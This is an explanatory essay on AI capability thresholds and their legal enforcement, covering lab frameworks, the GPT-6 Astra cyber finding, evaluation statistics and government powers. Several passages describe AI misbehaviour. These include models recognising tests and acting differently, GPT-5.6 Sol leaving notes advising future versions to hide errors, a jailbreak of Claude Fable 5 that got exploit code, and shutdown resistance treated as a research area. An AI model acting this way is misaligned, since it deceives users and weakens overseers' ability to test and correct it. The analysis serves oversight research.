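| Biology and chemistry | Gives novices meaningful help in creating known threats | Enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or produces a biological threat without human intervention |
| Cybersecurity | Automates attacks on reasonably hardened targets, or finds and exploits useful flaws automatically | Finds and exploits unknown flaws in many hardened critical systems without human intervention, or carries out novel attacks on hardened targets given only a general goal |
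| AI self-improvement | Equivalent to giving every OpenAI researcher a strong mid-career research engineer as an assistant | Fully automates AI research, shown by a superhuman research agent or by progress at five times the 2024 pace for several months |

OpenAI begins with automated tests and chooses in advance the score on each that indicates a model may have reached a level. It can then order what it calls deep dives, such as attacks by human experts, laboratory studies or outside evaluations. An internal Safety Advisory Group weighs the scores along with all the other evidence and makes a recommendation, OpenAI's leadership decides, and a committee of the board oversees the decision.

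A model at the High level needs adequate safeguards before release. At the Critical level, it also needs them during development, whether or not OpenAI intends to release it. This partly closes the gap METR identified in rules that apply only at deployment.

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy also has thresholds for particular dangers, including automated AI research and novel biological or chemical weapons. Anthropic publishes a written argument about the risk rather than relying on a test score. Its *Risk Report* (August 2026) bases its case about misaligned models on eight claims, including that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities and that the company's threat modelling is sufficient. Outside reviewers can challenge individual claims, but they have no passing score to check.

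Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, revised in September 2025, sets thresholds called "critical capability levels". A model at one of these levels could cause severe harm unless the developer takes precautions. The levels cover weapons, hacking, harmful manipulation and AI research, and there are exploratory levels for models that might undermine human control. When early-warning tests detect that a model is approaching a level, DeepMind prepares a response plan. It reviews a safety case before releasing a model that has reached a level.

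### GPT-6 Astra reaches the Critical level

OpenAI first applied its Critical level to a model in August and September 2026. A model reaches this level in cybersecurity if it meets either of two conditions. The first is to find and exploit *zero-days*, flaws that the software's makers don't know about, in many well-protected systems without human help.

On 7 August, OpenAI said in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the level. The company had run the relevant tests over the previous few days and come to this conclusion the night before. It paused internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security requirements, restricted the model's access to networks and tools, and began monitoring its reasoning for risky behaviour.

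OpenAI took precautions before it had evidence that Astra was over the Critical threshold. A developer that had to establish this before acting could have continued as usual for several more weeks. A law could likewise impose temporary duties when there is reasonable suspicion that a model is over a threshold, and permanent duties after a finding that it is.

In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI estimated that its new monitoring used computation equal to about 20% of the run-time computation it monitored. If a monitor detects a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it alerts the safety, security and research teams. If they cannot establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm, they should pause the activity.

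OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September 2026, says that Astra meets the threshold and describes the evidence. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of turning known flaws into working attacks. OpenAI worried that the model had seen some of the answers in training, so it built another test from 20 serious flaws that had become public more recently, all in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in Google's Chrome browser. Astra succeeded far more often than GPT-5.6 Sol, and it found and used two zero-days during the test.

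Human experts then tested Astra on a hardened browser and operating system. It built an attack that could escape the browser's protections and run commands on the computer when the browser opened a file. On the operating system, it combined several flaws to give an ordinary user account full control.

This is impressive evidence, but it is debatable whether the published examples amount to "many" critical systems or show that Astra could exploit flaws of every severity. OpenAI based its conclusion on the whole investigation. That seems sensible for a company deciding whether to add safeguards, and more cautious than waiting for a longer list of broken systems. A prosecutor would find it harder to persuade a court to read "many" the same way.

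The consequence of reaching the level is not entirely clear. Under the 2025 framework, OpenAI should "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards and security controls that meet a Critical standard. On 18 August it said that its largest planned reinforcement learning run remained on hold and that it would revise the framework. It restarted the run on 28 August after setting new safety and security requirements. On 1 September it declared Astra's safeguards sufficient for release, and it released the model two days later with its advanced hacking abilities restricted.

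OpenAI reported results for some of those safeguards. In attempts to get round the models' restrictions, Astra refused 91.5% of prohibited requests and Sol refused 59%. In a simulation based on the Hugging Face incident, Sol targeted surrounding infrastructure in 56% of tests and Astra never did. These are large improvements, but OpenAI didn't give a minimum score that a Critical model must reach. Outsiders therefore can't easily tell whether OpenAI had met the condition for resuming development, or how it would decide the next case.

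The threshold's effect is also hard to separate from that of the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI paused some training for two weeks after the attack, which didn't involve Astra. The threshold certainly led to stricter treatment of Astra, but alarm over the attack may have done as much to slow development.

OpenAI has since relied less on a single determination about a model. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* recommends structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues, but treats a full safety case as an aspiration. According to its *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026), a model must pass one safety review to move from research to internal use and another before release. OpenAI has held back GPT-6.1 Astra under its tighter standards.

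### Anthropic's test for automated AI research

A company reaches Anthropic's threshold for AI research when AI makes capabilities improve twice as fast and the increase lasts. To apply it, Anthropic would need to know how fast its models were improving before, how fast they are improving now, and how much of the difference is due to AI.

As of September 2026, Anthropic had not declared that it was over this threshold. It estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 times in its system card for Claude Opus 5.5, according to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. METR was then partway through an 11-week investigation, with access to internal data and staff.

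METR published its results on 5 November. It measured progress with Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. It estimated that progress was running at 1.9 times the earlier pace (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI, and Marketplace's *What happens if AI becomes its own successor?* (2026) puts the share at about 80%.

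Those figures put Anthropic close to the threshold, but it could be on either side. An increase from 1 to 1.9 is 0.9, and 80% of that is 0.72, so AI alone would have multiplied the pace by about 1.7. The same calculation gives 1.4 at the bottom of METR's interval and 2.4 at the top.

Individual productivity is a poor substitute for this measurement. The Indian Express reports that staff who used Anthropic's most capable internal model said they were about 12 times as productive as without AI. If people write code much faster but still wait for experiments to finish, their work can speed up far more than the company's overall progress. The figure also came from informal polls and interviews.

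According to thezvi, someone who looked only at public models could argue that Claude Mythos had been a single jump and that the underlying pace hadn't changed. That argument was much harder to sustain once unreleased models were considered. METR had access to those models but could not publish everything it relied on. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that heavy redactions made METR's work harder to check, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He said that revealing what caused the speed-up could help others go faster.

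In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. A model could therefore cross a capability threshold and still be judged to pose a low catastrophic risk.

In the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, dated 9 November, Anthropic said that it did not consider the model to have met the threshold, though it was uncertain. On 10 November, in a filing for its stock market listing, Anthropic said that it had met the threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) explains that both statements can be true because the system card is about one model, while the filing is about the company's overall rate of progress and what it expects from future models.

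This is a problem for a law that restricts AI *systems*, because the doubling comes from several models, the researchers who use them and the company's computers, and perhaps no single model is responsible for it. To enforce Anthropic's threshold, a regulator might have to restrict how the whole company does research.

The two companies also set very different thresholds. Anthropic's is a doubling of the pace of progress, while OpenAI's numerical sign of a Critical level is a fivefold increase over the pace of 2024. A company progressing at three times its earlier pace because of AI would exceed Anthropic's threshold but remain below OpenAI's fivefold mark.

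Anthropic's policy also commits it to less than it once did. A critic quoted by thezvi in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* objects that version 3 of the policy abandoned unilateral commitments to slow or stop when the company can't give enough assurance about risk. The current policy relies partly on published goals. One goal, described in Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026), was to develop an internal method for finding ways around its safeguards that would match the results of outside testers. Anthropic had "moderate confidence" that it could do this by January 2027 and finished in October. Public goals with dates are useful, but development doesn't depend on meeting them.

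Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that at the end of November Anthropic postponed initial training of its next frontier model from November to January. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called the delay a proactive step to meet a higher safety standard and said no incident had prompted it.

### Thresholds without a definition of autonomy

In 2025 OpenAI replaced its "Model Autonomy" tracked category with AI self-improvement, which it tracks formally, and two areas that it only researches. One is long-range autonomy, which means carrying out, without human direction, a long series of actions that could cause severe harm. The other is the ability to replicate, acquire resources and resist shutdown. OpenAI set no formal thresholds for these two areas because it thought it didn't yet understand well enough how they could lead to harm.

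Autonomy still matters within the remaining categories. Astra's Critical level depends partly on whether it can find and exploit flaws "without human intervention", and one way to reach the Critical level in biology is to complete a production cycle unaided. Testers can check both abilities without deciding how autonomous a system is in general or whether it is narrow, so OpenAI's cyber threshold could apply to the specialised hacking system that most definitions of superintelligence would exclude.

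This is good evidence that regulators could restrict some dangerous capabilities before anyone agrees on a definition of AGI. But a system can be dangerous in a way that nobody has listed. An agent that was mediocre at hacking, biology and AI research but very good at acquiring money and avoiding shutdown might not reach any of OpenAI's tracked levels. To cover such an agent, OpenAI would need to make replication, which it already researches, a tracked category.

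Companies also decide which dangers to list. Goldman and Kahn (2025) reported in *OpenAI updated its safety framework* that OpenAI's 2025 revision removed persuasion. OpenAI said that persuasion didn't fit its criteria for severe harm and that many of the problems needed society-wide solutions. Google DeepMind did the opposite five months later, adding a level for harmful manipulation.

The wording of a level can also be disputed. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique on a web forum, called the High level for cybersecurity vague and the Critical level extremely high. It also warned that AI might help human hackers enormously before it could automate their work. Astra reached the Critical level less than 17 months after OpenAI published the revised framework, so that level was at least not too high to be useful. The warning about human hackers still applies to a threshold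 that depends on automation.

OpenAI has also reserved the right to relax its safeguards if a rival releases a High or Critical model without comparable ones. It must first confirm the release, find that relaxing its safeguards would not meaningfully increase overall risk, announce the change and remain more protective than the rival. These conditions limit the exception, but OpenAI would judge whether it had met them while facing competitive pressure to relax its safeguards.

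Governments have begun to give these policies some legal force. SB 53 requires a large developer to publish how it sets and assesses thresholds for catastrophic risk, but lets the developer choose them. In May, OpenAI (2026) published a *Frontier Governance Framework* to explain how its practices fit Californian and European requirements. It includes risk tiers for harmful manipulation and loss of control, neither of which is a tracked category in the Preparedness Framework. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI lists both, which suggests that public rules can lead a company to cover more risks even when the company writes the details.

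OpenAI now wants companies to adopt some common thresholds. *People must remain in control of the future*, which it published on 30 November 2026, proposes limits on how far superintelligence may exceed people. Developers would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before passing each threshold, and the first would focus on whether people can still monitor the model. The limits could rise as safety techniques and human abilities improve.

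OpenAI would base these thresholds on *perplexity*, along with other tests. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. If the model gives the correct next tokens probabilities p₁, p₂, and so on up to pₙ, its perplexity is

(p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(−1/n)

For example, if a model gives four correct tokens probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/4 and 1/8, their product is 1/256 and the model's perplexity is 4. This is the same average uncertainty as choosing among four equally likely tokens. Lower perplexity means better prediction.

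Perplexity measures the result of training, so unlike compute it reflects better algorithms and data. But the scores depend on the text used and on how each model divides it into tokens. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, acknowledges that they are hard to compare between laboratories and miss improvements from step-by-step reasoning, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026). OpenAI has published its models' scores over time, but it calculated them on its internal code, and outsiders can't verify them.

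## How would a test show that a system is over the line?

To enforce a capability line, a regulator has to apply the statute's wording to a particular system. The regulator chooses a threat, designs tasks to represent it, elicits the model's best performance on them, scores the results, allows a margin for error and decides whether the system is over the line. A mistake at any step can lead to the wrong decision, and many common mistakes make the system look less capable than it is.

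### From a threat to a set of tasks

*What Makes an Evaluation Useful?* (Gekker, Segal and colleagues, 2025) recommends starting with the decision that the test will inform. In its example, an official must decide whether to allow the release of an AI system that might help software developers with no security training to attack critical infrastructure. She is worried only about insiders, such as a programmer who already works for a power company. He can write code and knows the company's network, so a model that helps with either adds little danger. He would need help moving between computers without setting off the security software, so that is the ability to test. The threshold might be that the model's code usually gets past standard defences.

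Gekker and colleagues want a threshold to be practical to measure, closely tied to the threat, and clear enough that experts who see the results agree on whether the system has crossed it. They want any argument about what the threshold means to happen before the test. After the test, everyone knows which interpretation would allow the product to be sold.

Company policies have often fallen short of this. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave Anthropic's policy at the time a score of 25% for defining its thresholds in numbers. Only the threshold for automated AI research was quantitative, and Anthropic didn't say how it would measure that threshold.

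There are at least two ways to choose the number. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) suggests deciding how much risk is acceptable and using that to help set the level of capability. Gekker and colleagues also suggest comparing the model with what attackers can already do, which is easier where nobody has reliable figures for the risk.

Test tasks can measure the wrong thing. Suppose testers hide a security flaw in some code to see whether a model can find it. If the flaw was in the training data, the model may remember it. If the flaw is newer, the model may look it up online. The testers can cut off the internet, but then the test no longer resembles a real attack, because real attackers are online. Memorisation usually shows as a gap between a model's scores on old, public problems and on new ones, which is why OpenAI gave GPT-6 Astra a second set of more recent flaws. Al Ramiah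 and colleagues also worry that capability tests miss threats nobody thought of, and the results would not show that kind of omission.

### Getting the model's best performance

A test can underestimate a model's ability if testers use a weak scaffold or stop the model too early.

McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, measured how much this matters. They gave six Anthropic and OpenAI models far more tokens than testers commonly allow, let them summarise their earlier work when they ran out of space, and let them submit more than one answer.

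| Test | Usual limit (tokens) | Larger limit (tokens) | Average gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| TerminalBench (work at a command line) | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
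| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

The gains varied a lot between models, and the FrontierMath result comes from only 12 problems. But if the legal line were at 50, a gain of 12 points would put a model that scored 45 over it. On other tests the extra tokens made almost no difference, so a regulator can't apply the same correction to every score.

A tester can check whether the token limit is holding down a model's score by plotting the score against the number of tokens. If the score is still rising at the largest limit, the test hasn't measured everything the model can do. In a set of hacking challenges, the scores of all ten models were still rising at 50 million tokens per attempt. A flat curve is better evidence that the model has reached its best score, although a different scaffold might still raise it.

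Newer models usually made better use of large token limits, so a regulator who kept the same small limit every year for consistency would underestimate the newest models most. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), where most of the McFadyen team work, accepts some of this error when it tracks progress in hacking. Its *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026) explains that a limit of 2.5 million tokens keeps results comparable over time but understates what models can do. Comparability matters less for a legal test, so the larger limit seems better.

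### Scoring the attempts

Testers also have to decide what counts as a success. On Humanity's Last Exam, repeated submissions raised the models' scores by 9.3 points without feedback on whether an answer was right, and by 25.2 points with it. McFadyen and colleagues counted a question as solved if any submission was correct. That rule suits hacking, where an attacker can see whether a stolen password works, but it would be a poor way to score medical advice, because a patient can't tell which of five diagnoses is right.

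Scoring each attempt as a pass or a fail also loses information. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, favors tests with milestones, so that testers can see when a model is approaching a threshold.

AISI did this with "The Last Ones", a simulated company network that an attacker takes over in 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a person 20 hours. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* describes the first test, in which the testers gave Anthropic's Mythos Preview access to the network, told it to attack, and allowed 100 million tokens for each of ten attempts. It was the first model to complete the takeover, succeeding three times and averaging 22 steps per attempt. Claude Opus 4.6, the next best model, averaged 16.

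AISI later tested a newer version of Mythos Preview, which completed six attempts out of ten. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed three.

Ten attempts leave a lot of uncertainty about the true success rate. With three successes, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 7% to 65%, and with six, from 26% to 88%. If the two versions of Mythos Preview were equally good, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about 37% of the time. The newer version is probably better, since it also completed a second network that the first version had failed to finish, but the counts alone don't establish that. If a law drew the line at completing half of all attempts, a regulator couldn't confidently place either version above or below it. Estimating the success rate to within ten percentage points would take about 100 attempts.

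The network was also easier to attack than many real ones, because it had no security staff defending it and the model faced no penalty for setting off alerts. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended company networks once it had access, but couldn't say whether it could attack well-defended ones. The result would support a legal finding only about the weakly defended networks.

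### Why absence is harder to show than presence

If the legal test is only whether a system can take over such a network at all, three successes are enough to show that it can. Even one would almost be enough, provided the testers had ruled out cheating and a leaked solution. McFadyen and colleagues required two successes in five attempts before they counted a task as one a model could do, to exclude lucky successes.

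Failures are much weaker evidence. Suppose a model fails all 30 of its attempts. If its true success rate were p, the chance of 30 failures in a row would be (1 − p)³⁰. Setting this equal to 5% gives p = 9.5%, so at 95% confidence the true rate could still be as high as 9.5%. Someone who tried ten times at that rate would succeed at least once with probability

1 − (1 − 0.095)¹⁰ = 63%

More testing lowers the upper limit on the model's success rate, but slowly. The model would have to fail 299 times in a row to bring the limit down to 1%. Even then, if the true rate were 1%, someone who made 100 attempts would have a 63% chance of at least one success. The calculation assumes that attempts are independent, which they won't be if some targets are beyond the model.

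All this concerns only the tasks and setup the testers used. AISI's second network, "Cooling Tower", imitates an organisation with industrial control systems. The first version of Mythos Preview never finished it because it got stuck in the ordinary office part of the network, so the test gave little evidence of whether the model could attack industrial equipment. The newer version finished Cooling Tower in three of ten attempts.

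Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024), in *Quantifying detection rates for dangerous capabilities*, treat test results as a lower bound on how dangerous a system is. In their model, tests can overlook a danger but can't report one that isn't there. If the tests are equally sensitive at every level, the chance of detecting that a system has crossed the threshold is

1 − exp(−r × (y − y\*))

where y is the system's true level of danger, y\* is the threshold, and r is how sensitive the tests are per point. With a threshold of 50 and r at 0.2, testers would detect a system at 53 only 45% of the time and one at 60 about 86% of the time. A system that has just crossed the line is therefore the easiest to miss. Bova and colleagues recommend dividing effort between tests near the current level of AI and tests for more severe dangers, because a severe test can catch a system that slipped past the others.

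The model simplifies by putting every danger on one scale, and nobody knows the real value of r. It still shows why a regulator who tests only at the line will tend to find out late that a system has crossed it.

### A trial with laboratory novices

When the threat is a person using AI for help, testers need to study people as well as models. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial of this kind. From June to August 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience had 39 four-hour sessions to work through five tasks that resemble the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence. They were randomly assigned to two groups. In one, 76 people could use only the internet. In the other, 77 could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety filters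 off. The assessors didn't know who had used AI.

The main measure was how many people completed the three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI did so (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%).

The confidence interval includes everything from a fall in the success rate to about a quarter of what it would have been without AI to a 2.6-fold increase, so this result doesn't prove that AI made no difference. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it, but the tasks turned out to be much harder. If AI had doubled the odds of success, raising the rate from 6.6% to about 12%, a trial of this size would have had only a 36% chance of detecting the effect.

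Other results favoured AI. The group that used it was ahead at 21 of the 22 steps tracked. In the cell-growing task, 68.8% succeeded with AI and 55.3% without it, a difference that fell just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance. When Hong and colleagues combined all five tasks after the fact, they estimated that AI raised success on a typical task by a factor of 1.4, with a range from 0.74 to 2.62. AI most likely helped novices modestly. A very large benefit looks unlikely, at least for those models and users.

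Elicitation was a problem in this study too. Participants had four hours of training in how to use AI, and 40% of the AI group never uploaded a photograph to a model. People determined to do harm might practise more. Hong and colleagues warn against using their results as a worst-case estimate, but a legislator considering a ban would want one.

They also changed some of the criteria. After the trial ended, they cut the amount of virus that counted as success to a fifth of the original figure, because they had only been able to supply limited materials. They did this before they knew which participants had used AI, so it shouldn't have favoured either group. In a licensing case, though, a developer whose product failed under the new figure would challenge the change.

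The biggest difficulty for a regulator is how long such a trial takes. Hong and colleagues published their results in February 2026, about six months after the trial ended. By then Anthropic had released Claude Opus 4.5 and OpenAI had released GPT-5.2, neither of which the participants had used. A regulator could use such a trial to check whether cheaper tests predict real harm, but running one for every licence would delay each model until it was out of date.

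### When a model recognises the test

AI models can often recognise that they are being tested, and may then behave differently from normal use. This mainly weakens a low score as evidence that a system is under the line.

The leading models have become better at recognising tests. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) asked 12 models to distinguish records of tests from records of real use. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. Between each company's oldest and newest models in the study, the score rose from 0.76 to 0.89 for Anthropic, from 0.78 to 0.83 for OpenAI and from 0.76 to 0.87 for Google. O'Brien, in *Evaluation Awareness*, cites a similar AISI result, in which Claude Opus 4.6 correctly identified tests 80% of the time, up from 72% for its predecessor.

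The growth in test recognition from one commercial release to the next is better established than any relationship with model size. *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models* (2025) reported a regular increase with size across 15 models with public weights. *Representational Depth of Evaluation Awareness Shifts With Scale in Open-Weight Language Models* (2026) found no uniform pattern across 11 such models. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) found only a weak increase with size and a larger effect from training models to follow instructions. Li and colleagues also point out that they measured whether models can recognise a test when asked. How often models act on this without a prompt remains an open question.

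### Where to set the trigger

Suppose the legal line is at 50 and the test has a measurement error of 3, meaning that scores for the same system follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 3. The regulator has to choose a *trigger*, the score at which she treats a system as over the line. She can set it at 50 or at a different score.

| Trigger | Chance of missing a system truly at 53 | Chance of flagging a system truly at 47 |
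|---|---|---|
| 45 | 0.4% | 75% |
| 50 | 16% | 16% |
| 56 | 84% | 0.1% |

With the trigger at 50, she misses about one in six systems that are truly at 53. Lowering the trigger to 45 almost eliminates those misses, but she then flags a legal system truly at 47 three times in four.

Under a licence, a wrongly flagged developer pays for further tests and its product reaches customers later, but it can usually appeal or apply again. If the regulator misses a system, the public bears the risk, often without knowing it. A trigger of 45 is defensible because a miss, unlike a false alarm, may do unlimited harm.

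Under a criminal ban, a false alarm could send an engineer to prison for building something legal. Courts therefore require strong proof, which in effect raises the score needed to convict. If a prosecutor needed a score of 56, two standard deviations above the line, she would almost never convict the developer of a system whose true score was 47. But she would also fail to convict the developers of 84% of systems whose true score was 53, and the public would bear the risk from those systems.

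The number of systems near the line also matters. If developers submit 100 systems with a true score of 47 and ten with a true score of 53, a regulator using a trigger of 45 will flag about 85 of them, of which only ten are over the line. That is acceptable if a flag leads to a second test, but a flag would be nearly useless as evidence in a criminal trial.

A legislator could therefore set 45 as the trigger for a pause and further tests, but require much stronger evidence for a conviction, including evidence of what the developer knew and intended.

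Running the test more times would reduce both errors. Four times as many attempts would typically halve the random error to 1.5, and with the trigger at 50 the regulator would then miss a system at 53 only 2% of the time. But repetition doesn't correct poor elicitation. If a weak scaffold takes four points off every score, a system truly at 53 will score 49 on average. The regulator would miss it 63% of the time with a random error of 3, and 75% of the time with a random error of 1.5, because the scores would cluster more closely around 49, which is below the trigger.

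### What the remedies cost

A trigger set below the line, such as 45, protects against poor elicitation as well as random error, and leaves room for improvements that users make after approval. Because of such improvements, *Safety Cases* (2024) argues that a developer who claims its model can't cause a catastrophe must show a large margin. GPT-2, a model from 2019, would easily pass. A leading model today may have no such margin in hacking, in which case a rule requiring one would in effect ban the model.

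Besides stopping systems that are legal, a margin may lead people to distrust the test, as Gekker and colleagues mention. If the test keeps raising false alarms, people may ignore it when the danger is real.

Testing during training would let a developer stop before its model crossed the line. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* notes that developers can't test constantly, so they act at a safety buffer below the threshold. They measure the buffer in months or in *effective compute*, which is training compute adjusted for better algorithms, and its size determines how often they must test. For example, a developer might plan to stop at a score of 45 when the line is 50. If the model's score rises by two points a month, it will go from 45 to 50 in two and a half months, so the developer must test more often than that.

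One test isn't enough, because a model can change while keeping the same name. According to Epoch AI, which maintains an index of AI capabilities, Anthropic had an early internal version of Mythos Preview and a much stronger one from April 2026, which its partners received. A certificate for "Mythos Preview" based on a test of the early version would not have described the model in use.

Each round of tests takes staff and computing power away from other work, and each extra test is another chance for a false alarm. A system whose true score is 44 has a 2% chance of scoring 50 or more in one test, but a 37% chance of doing so at least once in 20 tests. A regulator could require a second test before acting, as long as the developer pauses training in the meantime.

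The remaining remedy is to put the burden of proof on the developer. This matters most when a test is inconclusive. If a system fails all 30 attempts, the regulator can't prove that it is over the line, and the developer can't prove that its true success rate is below 9.5%. The developer can then release the system only if the burden of proof is on the regulator.

Putting the burden of proof on the developer gives it a reason to pay for better evidence. The 299 failures needed to bring the limit down to 1% would use about 30 billion tokens at the allowance AISI gave Mythos Preview. A large company can afford that, but a university might not be able to. The developer would also benefit from testing its model badly, since weak elicitation produces more failures. The regulator would therefore have to set a minimum standard for elicitation and check the score at several token allowances, whoever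 runs the tests.

This approach becomes harder as models improve. *Safety Cases* expects that any AI able to automate half of all cognitive tasks would have some dangerous abilities, so its developer couldn't honestly claim that it had none. The developer would have to argue instead that its safeguards were good enough. Under a licensing regime, the regulator can approve a system over the threshold if its safeguards are adequate, but a ban based purely on capability would prohibit the system regardless of its safeguards.

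In criminal law, the prosecution normally has to prove guilt, and legislators would find it hard to justify imprisoning engineers for failing to prove a system harmless. They could instead make it an offence to train or release certain systems without approval. The prosecutor would then need to prove only that the developer had no approval, just as a prosecutor can prove that someone drove without a licence without showing that they drive badly. The argument about what the system can do would take place earlier, in front of the licensing authority. Legislators would still need a simple rule for who has to apply, and they could base it on training compute, although compute is a flawed measure of capability.

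## Who could enforce the line, and how?

Even if a prosecutor only has to prove that a developer had no approval, someone must first discover that the system exists. An outside authority's ability to find out about a system and intervene changes as the developer plans, trains, uses in-house, releases and modifies it.

| Stage | What an authority can find out | What it can stop |
|---|---|---|
| Planning | Orders for chips, cloud computing and electricity; the developer's plans, if the law requires it to file them | The training run, by refusing approval |
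| Training | How much computing the run uses; test results for unfinished versions, if the developer shares them | The rest of the run |
| Internal use | Very little without people or records inside the company | The use, if the law covers unreleased models |
| Release | What the product can do, because officials can test it as customers | Sales, and access to a model on the developer's servers |
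| Later modification | Changes the developer reports, but few of those its customers make | Access through the developer, but not copies people have downloaded |

Planning is the easiest stage to watch, because a developer has to get chips and power from other companies, and the law can require those companies to report. Once training starts, most of the useful evidence is inside the laboratory. According to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*, OpenAI found that during training GPT-5.6 Sol began leaving instructions advising future versions to hide errors from users. An outsider would have needed the training records to discover that.

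A line enforced at release would miss internal use, including that of the unreleased research model behind most of the Hugging Face attack. Testing the finished model would also miss the company's procedures, such as whether its monitoring covers every place where staff use the model. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) says the danger depends on these procedures as well as on the model.

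Enforcing the line at release could make internal use more attractive. A company whose model is over the line can't sell it, but could still use it to write code and design the next model.

### Powers that governments already have

Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. It can demand documents, test a model itself or appoint experts to do so, and require the developer to reduce a risk. It can also have the model restricted, withdrawn or recalled from the European market. A developer that doesn't comply risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. These powers mainly concern models on the European market, so the Commission can do little about a model that a company keeps inside an American laboratory.

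An Illinois law, SB 315, will require annual audits starting in 2028, but a developer could train, use and replace a model between two audits.

The US federal government relies on cooperation with developers. According to Truth on the Market's *You Can't Export-Control the Future*, President Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026 concerns how to benchmark the most advanced models, who gets early access to them and how developers coordinate releases with the government. In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic promises officials early access to any model that materially advances capabilities relevant to national security, so that they can test the model and its safeguards before a broad release.

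The review is voluntary, but a company may find it hard to refuse. The White House asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to a small number of government-approved partners, as Gold (2026) reported in *White House lifts export control on Anthropic*. OpenAI said such a process shouldn't become the long-term default.

In September the leading companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which is also voluntary. It encourages them to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator", according to CNBC's *AI's quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026), but does not specify who pays the auditor, what the auditor may see or whom the auditor reports to.

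States can also sue. In November, California sued OpenAI, and the state's attorney general described the Hugging Face attack as one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control", according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. A lawsuit may deter other companies, but it comes after the incident.

### The withdrawal of Claude Fable 5

In June 2026 the US government forced one of the most capable AI models off the market for 18 days. Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which use the same underlying model, on 9 June. Mythos has fewer safeguards and went only to trusted partners for defensive security work. Fable went on general sale with *classifiers*, smaller AI systems that block potentially dangerous requests.

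On 12 June the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to deny both models to all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) called the order unprecedented. Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality in real time, so it cut off everyone.

The government was worried about a *jailbreak*, a way round a model's safeguards. Researchers at Amazon had got Fable to identify flaws in software and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit a flaw. Anthropic later gave the same tasks to other models. Several weaker models found the same flaws, and every model tested, including the much less capable Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the exploit code. If that is right, the jailbreak gave attackers nothing new. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this conclusion, and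 outsiders can't easily compare it with the government's reasoning because, according to Gold, the risks that the two sides worked on are undisclosed.

The legal basis was export control. Commerce used an "is informed" letter, which confidentially tells one company that it now needs a licence to export something. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds several problems with this. One provision Commerce cited concerns military-intelligence users in specified countries, including Russia and China, yet the order covered nearly all foreigners. Commerce also cited a power to impose interim controls on emerging technology, but that doesn't settle whether using Fable is an export at all.

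Under the export rules, giving controlled technology to a foreigner in the United States can count as exporting it, but only if the company "releases" it. Fable's users send prompts and get answers without seeing the model's weights or code. Commerce could argue that the answers still release the technology, because a rival can train its own model on enough of them, which is called *distillation*. But the rules don't treat giving a foreigner a program's machine-readable form as this kind of export, even though a skilled engineer can sometimes work out the source code from it. The order had a stronger legal basis for Anthropic employees who handled the weights directly.

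Other lawyers were less sceptical. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, called the legal authority plausible but the facts unclear. Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer, sued on 23 June, arguing that the order exceeded every power the government might rely on.

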